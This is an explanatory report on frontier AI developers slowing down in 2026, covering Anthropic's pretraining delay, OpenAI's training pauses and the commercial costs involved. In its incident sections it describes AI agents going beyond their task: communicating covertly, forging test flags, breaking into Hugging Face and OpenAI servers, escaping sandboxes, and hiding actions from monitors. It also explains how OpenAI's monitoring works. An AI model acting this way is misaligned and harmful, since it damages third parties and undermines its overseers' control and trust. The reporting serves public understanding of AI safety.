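# When an AI developer slows down while markets and governments want speed

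## Background: who wants AI to slow down and who needs it to speed up

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The industry calls these systems frontier models and the companies developers or labs. Developers have mostly competed to advance as fast as money and computer chips allow. In 2026 several of their leaders said publicly that progress had become too fast for safety work to keep up, and some slowed parts of their own work though no law required it. But investors had put money into the industry expecting progress to continue, and the US government wanted its companies to stay ahead of China's. A developer that chooses to slow down therefore disappoints its investors and, in the United States, the government.

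### How a frontier model is made and sold

A frontier model goes through several stages before anyone pays for it. In pretraining, it picks up its basic abilities from a very large body of data. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A model learning to write software has to run it somewhere, so developers provide a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model's code can reach. Staff also test the model, often in the same kind of sandbox, to find out what it can do and how dangerous it might be.

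A company's own staff then seem to work with its best model for several weeks or even months before the public can use it, according to *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Outsiders rarely see this period, and some research models never go on sale. After release, customers pay for inference, which means running a finished model to answer their requests.

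A developer can slow down at any of these points. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did so at the earliest. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of its next flagship model would start at least six weeks late, while smaller research went on. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, slowed a later stage. After an incident in July, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A developer could also keep its own researchers from using new models. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, suggests a rule under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

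A company could also finish a model and hold it back while testers examine it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes such release delays from a slowdown in capabilities, since the models keep improving inside the company. A delay also lengthens the time in which only the developer has the best model. Fist and Khan worry about the power such a gap could give a single firm, so a delay may make that problem worse.

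Slowing AI development doesn't require anyone to use less AI. Training new models and serving existing ones use the same computing power, so a developer that trains less can serve more. The AI Futures Project argues that if a government made companies spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, frontier development would in effect pause, even with every chip in use. The group acknowledges that some progress would continue, because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times for *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* that companies could keep serving customers with current models during a pause, and Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected growth to slow only a little. A company could therefore increase sales without improving its models,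 at least while customers remain content with what they have.

People use "slowing down" to mean different things. A voluntary slowdown is any decision by a company, not required by law, to advance capabilities more slowly than it could. A pause is stricter, because it completely stops a named activity, such as a training run, for a time. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefer the word "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside assessors to confirm that they have, but he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". An older essay, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, defines slowing down much more broadly, including even a general decline in funding.

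It also matters whether one developer slows regardless of what the others do (a unilateral slowdown) or several slow by agreement or under a common rule (a coordinated one). Amodei's plan contains both. Anthropic committed on its own to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access like an employee's. He argues that limiting the rate of progress requires the rest of the industry, and eventually other countries, to take part.

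### Why some developers want more time

Calls for a slowdown go back at least to 2023, and Amodei thinks they made little sense then. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. They have plenty to study in present models. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on safety. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building AI and the July incident.

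Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the full term for a system that could design and develop its successor entirely on its own, and adds that no such system exists yet and that one is not inevitable. One worry is that people would have less time to check each generation. Another is that if a model with a rare tendency to act against its developers' intentions builds the next model, the tendency could become more common and harder to understand.

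By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

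The evidence on the models' judgement about what to try next is thinner. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that the models can help researchers catch mistakes but are still some way from replacing them.

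It is less clear than Amodei's essay suggests whether any of this has sped up AI progress overall. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Fist and Khan found the evidence mixed. Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos 5 model points to a steeper trend, but the independent capability index from Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Bottlenecks could also slow the loop. At Anthropic, code is now written faster than people can review it. The first reason for slowing down is therefore in good part a forecast, made by a company that sees more of the relevant data than any outsider but also has a product to promote.

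### The Hugging Face incident

The second reason is that in July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task with little supervision.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To see what the models could do, it ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. For 198 of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without the internet, but the agents could reach an internal store of software packages. On July 8, some agents that were stuck discovered they could leave each other messages in the store's directory names. Agents in training had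 been using the same store to exchange messages since May. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what it meant.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, by July 12 they had administrator-level access, or close to it, to several clusters of machines.

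Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to forge the flags. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got each flag, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did nothing to raise their scores. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% quickly joined in and a few refused.

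Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on July 19. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events a day later.

The independent investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, focused on a single week in July, and did not check the company's own report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what is known about the earlier months and the missing safeguards. It says that its monitoring system did not cover these tests, and that the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

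A sceptic can fairly read those figures as the story of one company that left its protections off, and conclude that the remedy is better security. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Amodei grants that no one was hurt and that the damage was small, but notes that similar, milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He worries about more capable systems behaving the same way. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July incident is decent evidence that AI systems can behave this way, but how capable they will become, and how soon, is his guess.

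### The case that the danger is overstated

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips that train and run many of the leading models, rejects warnings of extinction from AI. In September he told CBS News that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was "0%" and that it was irresponsible to scare people, as reported in Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. He thinks such predictions have no basis in science, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). He also suspects the motives of the people making them, as the headline of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, shows. Huang said companies that ask for a slowdown are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", meaning liability for harm that their products cause.

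Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, described a different motive to the Los Angeles Times. He said Anthropic and OpenAI have grown large enough to shape regulation and could use that influence to keep competitors out.

Both suspicions deserve weight, as does the fact that Nvidia sells the chips, but everyone in the dispute has a motive, so motives do little to settle it. Huang's claim is narrower than it sounds. A person can be certain that the world will not end in 2030 and still fear that a swarm of agents will wreck a large part of the internet. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) notes that Huang had said weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The remaining disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest. It concerns how likely serious damage short of extinction is, and whether the whole industry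 should slow down because of it. Amazon rejects the choice between progress and safety and says that companies should release models when they are ready and safe.

### Who pays for a slowdown and who benefits

Developers depend on outside money and huge numbers of chips. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and announced its delay eleven days later. UA.News describes the listing as the largest stock-market flotation in history. A developer that slows down hopes to gain time for safety work without losing financial backing or its place among the leaders.

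Investors and suppliers expect growth. A share's price reflects the profits its buyers expect, and for an AI company or a chipmaker, many of those profits depend on models that do not exist yet. This is why chip shares could fall on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay even though no customer had stopped using AI.

Governments treat a lead in AI as economic and military strength. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" President Trump wrote in September, with China in mind. Amodei partly shares this outlook. He argues that US companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese labs remain free to advance, The Indian Express reported. ChinaTalk estimates that those labs are about six to seven months behind, and argues that an American slowdown would shrink the lead less than people assume because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

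A simple example shows why slowing down alone is difficult for a company. Suppose three developers each carry an equal risk of causing a disaster, and one of them stops. This removes at most a third of the total risk. Everyone shares that benefit, including the company's rivals, but the company bears most of the losses, in sales of future models and perhaps in staff and investors. The reduction in risk may not last either. If customers and capital move to the other two developers, they can go faster, and the less careful of them may end up in front.

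Anthropic made much the same argument in June. It said that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it mainly changes who leads. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same in a way they could all verify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* compares this arrangement to arms control, and Anthropic admits that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

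A company that slows down keeps some of the benefit. A developer that cannot control its models has its own reasons to wait, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed its pretraining in November without the verified agreement it had described in June. In announcing the delay, Amodei argued that only a law would make other developers comply.

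## What developers have done to slow down

In 2026 developers withheld finished models, temporarily kept new ones out of research, moved staff to safety work, paused training and postponed a pretraining run. These measures slow a company by very different amounts. Delaying pretraining has the widest effect because every later stage has to wait for it. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that neither company stopped developing.

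### Amodei's plan for the whole industry

Both companies had already paused some training when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. His essay proposed a three-step plan to slow the whole industry.

First, every developer would accept embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside the bank's own staff. The rest of the plan depends on this step because rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down unless somebody can confirm it.

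Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where competition law would otherwise prevent this. Third, the US and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. If the plan worked, American developers would gain time for safety research without losing their commercial position or the country's lead.

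OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, but both companies have struggled to keep it in full. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators can't see everything an employee can, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer. METR published its findings on November 5, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

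On November 30, the day Amodei published a second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said in a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than lose control of it. They asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches objects that the statement contains no capability threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. The statement gives OpenAI no particular reason to slow down this year.

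Others rejected the plan or carried on as before. Huang dismissed the warnings behind it, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson called the proposal unrealistic and mostly aimed at political control of AI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the same trend that worried Amodei. Google's release dates show no sign of a slowdown, though it may have finished training the models months earlier.

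### Holding back finished models

A developer can withhold a model from everyone, offer it first to selected partners, or limit its use among the company's own staff. Anyone can check whether a model is on sale, but finding out when the company would otherwise have released it is much harder.

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. It announced the model in April, calling it too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group got access to it the same day, which shows that a company withholding a model for safety reasons also has to secure it. In October, Amodei wrote on X that by holding the model back, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

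OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The decision came during a training pause at OpenAI, but the company had already built the model.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes two further restrictions that Anthropic disclosed in November. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect customers trying to use a model for harm. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model until it could do more testing. The limit on staff matters more for the pace of development, because it can deprive researchers of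 the new model's help. The effect of the release pause is hard to judge, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, only three weeks before the announcement.

### Waiting before a new model does research

Developers can use a model to help build its successor before customers can buy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a temporary limit on this at Anthropic, as one of several voluntary measures. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that period, staff may use the model for safety, security and alignment work (making a model behave as its developers intend) once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use.

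Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may grow longer. He wants a law to require 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. If six more generations of Claude bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, six such waits add up to only 84 days. In September, he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50, when in Häggström's view the driver should stop the car. After reading the second essay, Häggström revised the 50 to 85.

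Even 84 days is an overestimate, because Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the waits. In practice, researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model would let them work 20% faster, then in 14 days with the old model they would do about 11.7 days' worth of work with the new one. Each wait would therefore delay them by a little over two days, or about two weeks over six generations. If each new model doubled their speed, the delay would be a week per generation, or six weeks in all.

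The rule therefore does little to slow research. A better reason for it is that it gives people some time to examine a new model before that model works on the next one. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a reaction from running away. Two weeks may be long enough to run a set of tests but too short to notice behaviour that nobody is looking for. OpenAI took until July to understand the messages its agents had been exchanging since May.

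It is also unclear who would notice if Anthropic broke the rule. The company decides which projects count as safety work and which as capabilities work, and many could count as either. For example, research on making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches replies that Amodei does not promise that anyone will check the 14 days, or keep and publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. A log would be a fairly easy remedy, at least if an evaluator could compare it with the company's computing records.

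### Moving staff to safety work

Anthropic has reassigned staff in two rounds. The first began in April, according to Fortune (2026), and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, and some pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, Axios reported.

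In the second round, Anthropic took people from the teams that make models more capable. Over the autumn it moved dozens of technical employees out of reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference for an indefinite period. On November 30 it said that more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were also moving.

Taking engineers off product features mostly delays changes that customers would see. The second round is more likely to slow the next model. Anthropic still depends on experienced people to review code and choose experiments, so losing 100 of them could hurt more than one would expect from the number.

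The one result Anthropic reports is that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It is hard to say how much safer this made Anthropic without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei thinks the number is typical of what companies across the industry are finding now that AI can search for flaws.

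### Pausing training after an incident

OpenAI's summer pause resulted from the Hugging Face incident and from concern about Astra, a model then in development. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored more limited code execution, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

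Some work stayed on hold for longer. When OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on August 18, it had not started its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In the meantime, it used smaller training runs to test the models' behavior and the new safeguards. The large run began on August 28, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. Many other Astra projects had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

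The pause has ended, but OpenAI now monitors its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Monitored research will therefore go more slowly than before on the same chips.

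OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models altogether. It resumed both after 11 days, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During those days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that an agent could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network before training resumed.

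Outsiders could confirm only part of this. OpenAI announced on October 23 that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review from earlier in the year that found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

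Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents. On July 30, the company said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. The models had been working without their normal cyber safeguards as part of the tests, and in one case an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a person.

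These pauses delayed both companies' work, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a company has to repair such breaches anyway, so the pauses are weak evidence that it will give up speed for safety. Such a pause also ends when the company believes it has fixed the problem, which gives researchers little time to study whether more capable models will cause different problems.

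### Delaying the next pretraining run

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had decided that the models needed better security and alignment than it could provide at the time. Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to an incident or a credible suspicion of one. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

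The summer's events had some influence on the choice. Amodei had urged every developer to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But Anthropic could have started on time, and no fault in its systems forced it to wait.

Much of the work aims to protect the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and it is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. It is also improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments. Before it uses a major new training method, it now assesses whether the method is safe and whether the model's behaviour can still be monitored. Some of these measures also help the business. The secure clusters, for example, will protect the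 company's research secrets from competitors.

Anthropic has not withdrawn any of its models, so current customers lose nothing. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says in a footnote that they will let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Better training methods discovered in December could make the January run more productive than the November run would have been. The next model may therefore arrive less than six weeks late, or six weeks late but somewhat better.

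Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter called Archimedes asked whether it was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the six weeks on their later training stages anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, answered that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

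There is better evidence in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the US before selling shares to the public. On October 26, more than a month before the essay, Anthropic used it to tell prospective shareholders that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to improve protection against theft. Tech Trenches sees this as proof that Anthropic presented one fact as a risk to investors and later as leadership to everyone else. But because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The filing is good evidence for a delay, but it doesn't show how much other work the delay displaced. Evaluators inside the company would be in the best position to find that out.

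This slowdown does not depend on what rivals do, unlike the one Anthropic described in June. But Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin.

### How much slowing this amounts to

Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay for Anthropic because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up half of its lead. He also says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The same delay would use up a quarter of a 6-month lead or an eighth of a 12-month lead.

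A six-week delay looks much smaller as time for safety research. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and gaining even one year would take almost nine such delays.

METR's findings from inside Anthropic widen the gap. On well-specified tasks, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. This is more direct evidence of acceleration than the mixed data from August, though it covers only one company and a kind of task that suits AI well. If the pace of progress has doubled, a complete stop of six weeks would cancel the acceleration for about three months, because the next six weeks at the new speed would produce as much progress as 12 weeks at the old one. Anthropic's delay cancels less because its smaller research projects continue.

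Amodei and Häggström can therefore both be right about the size of the measures, which are large for a company worried about its place in the race but small for anyone hoping to gain a year for safety research. They still disagree about whether Anthropic should do much more without waiting for its rivals. Häggström thinks it should, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

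RogerDearnaley, another commenter on LessWrong, defended Anthropic with a simple calculation. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when another company does, Anthropic would make matters worse by dropping out. But this overstates the benefit of staying in the race, because Anthropic might not win. If Anthropic is one of three developers equally likely to get there first, its participation raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. That gain would disappear if competition from Anthropic made the others hurry enough to lower the chance of a good outcome by seven percentage points, whoever wins. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so the example can't show who is right, but it does show that the case for staying in the race depends heavily on how rivals respond.

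RogerDearnaley also pointed out that Anthropic's measures go well beyond the six weeks, because it is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. He added that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much this autumn. OpenAI's two announced training pauses total about 25 days, and the delay to its largest run and the extra monitoring add to that. If Anthropic's closest rival also lost several weeks, Anthropic would fall behind it by much less than six weeks.

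## What a developer loses by slowing alone

A developer that slows down while its rivals carry on can lose some of its technical lead, customers, staff and influence over the industry. It also gets less use out of computing power it has already agreed to buy. It can make up some of these losses once it returns to full speed, but others compound. A company that loses revenue has less to spend on chips and researchers, which may delay its next model further and reduce its revenue again.

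Anthropic's six-week delay is a useful case for estimating these costs because the company has just disclosed its finances to investors. But most of the estimates are forecasts, since the postponed model would not have been on sale yet.

### The technical lead

Epoch AI's capability index combines the results of many tests into one score. The best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 to 1.7 points. In September, OpenAI's best model was about 2 points ahead of Anthropic's. If Anthropic had then made no progress for six weeks while OpenAI kept to the trend, the gap would have almost doubled. If OpenAI had stopped instead, it would have lost most of its lead.

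These figures assume that a delay stops all progress, which exaggerates the loss for a company that continues its smaller research projects. If Anthropic's research during the delay later saves it two weeks, the net delay is four weeks and the loss is about 1.1 points.

Gaps of this size appear and disappear with each release. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, has its own index, which uses a different scale. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), though only selected customers could use the model. Three weeks later, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 but came third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.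 Anthropic therefore had the top-ranked model less than two weeks before it announced its delay. But the ranking covers only models that outsiders can test, so it is weak evidence of how far each company has got with its next one.

A company that delays for six weeks stays six weeks behind if its competitor improves at the same rate, and it can catch up if the competitor has to stop for its own reasons, as OpenAI did twice this year. The gap could widen if the leader uses its better model to do research faster. A 10% speedup would add another five weeks to the lead within a year. Nobody has shown that a lead of one or two index points brings such a speedup, and the company behind can copy methods that the leader has already proved to work.

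### Revenue from later models

A simple formula gives a first estimate of the lost sales. If a company's revenue doubles every T months and a delay moves its whole growth curve back by d months, its revenue on any later date will be 2^(−d/T) times what it would have been. A delay of 1.5 months therefore lowers revenue by about 16% if revenue doubles every six months, or about 8% if it doubles once a year.

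Anthropic has been growing much faster than that. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate revenue doubles about every three months, and the formula gives a loss of about 28%. But the company expects its growth to slow, so 28% is probably too high for a model that goes on sale in 2027.

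As long as revenue keeps growing at the same rate, the percentage of revenue lost to a delay stays the same and the loss in dollars rises. The company stops losing revenue once growth levels off, because it then catches up to where it would have been. Suppose a company is on course to grow from $50 billion a year to $200 billion and stay there. If it is delayed by six weeks, each part of the extra $150 billion a year arrives six weeks late, and the company loses about $19 billion in total, whatever path the growth takes.

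The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because in it all growth depends on the next model. Growth can also come from customers finding new uses for current models.

The formula also fails when a company has more demand than computing power to meet it. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had consistently been in this position. A better model might let such a company charge more, but the company couldn't serve many more requests. A delay could even help for a while by freeing chips from training.

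The accounts allow a rough estimate of that gain. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $345 million a week on computing, and at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers. Each dollar spent serving them brought in almost $7 of revenue. If a six-week delay let the company move 5% of its computing from research to customers, and those chips earned as much as the ones already serving customers, it would gain about $700 million in sales.

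This is probably the best case, because demand may be weaker now. Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks its customers' spending on tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge for their models. That spending barely grew in August and September, though usage kept rising, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). In October it was only 1.65% higher than in September. If this pattern is general, extra capacity may lower prices more than it raises revenue.

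### How easily customers can leave

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than three months' revenue at its second-quarter pace. It has been trying to move customers to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in exchange for cheaper tokens.

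Switching between developers has also become technically easy. Routing services send each of a company's requests to whichever model best suits the company's preferences on cost, speed or quality. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) describes how its reporter tried one and was using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in under 30 seconds. In March, several Fortune 500 executives said they did not want to settle on one model yet, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026).

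Still, many customers seem to add a supplier rather than replace one. The share of firms on Ramp that pay Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in the year to October, while the share that pay OpenAI stayed at 40.6%. This is only suggestive, because new customers may have replaced some who left OpenAI. A developer that falls behind may therefore keep most of its customers for some time but get a smaller share of their budgets. It can win that money back with a better model, because switching back can take a customer as little as 30 seconds.

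Customers who leave are less likely to return if they have rebuilt their work around a rival's products. A company whose programmers have spent months with Google's coding tools, for example, has a reason to stay even after Claude improves. A long slowdown gives customers more time to settle in elsewhere.

### Google's gains in November

Google released Neon on November 18, after Anthropic had put off its pretraining run. In Artificial Analysis' tests of coding agents, Neon scored 59, against 58 for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, a difference that could be mostly rounding. Neon was much cheaper, at an average of $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 for Opus and $15.47 for Fable. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reported that Google's own comparison still had Opus ahead on two tests.

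Some customers responded quickly. OpenRouter, a routing service that many software developers use, publishes its users' spending figures. On Sunday, November 29, users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. Google's models received 51.5% of the two companies' combined total, according to 中财网's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. A month earlier, Google's share had been about a quarter, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026).

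Anthropic's delay can hardly have caused this, because Amodei announced the delay the next day and the postponed model would have been months from release anyway. OpenRouter's head of insights thought Gemini's performance on complex coding mattered more than its price.

One Sunday is also poor evidence about the whole market. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) points out that the figures measure activity on one service, not the companies' total revenue. Businesses also use AI much less at weekends. On Ramp, Sunday accounted for only 6.3% of a week's tokens in the third quarter, so Sunday's OpenRouter figures may give hobbyists and small start-ups more weight than usual. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that when larger companies pay to use models through their own software, 55% of the spending goes to Anthropic and 9%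 to Google. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but the gap is wide enough that Google is probably still far behind.

The delay will matter when the next Claude generation comes out, because more competing models will already be out. At its autumn pace, Google would release about three more models during a six-week delay, though some would be small improvements or cheaper versions.

### Chips and data centres

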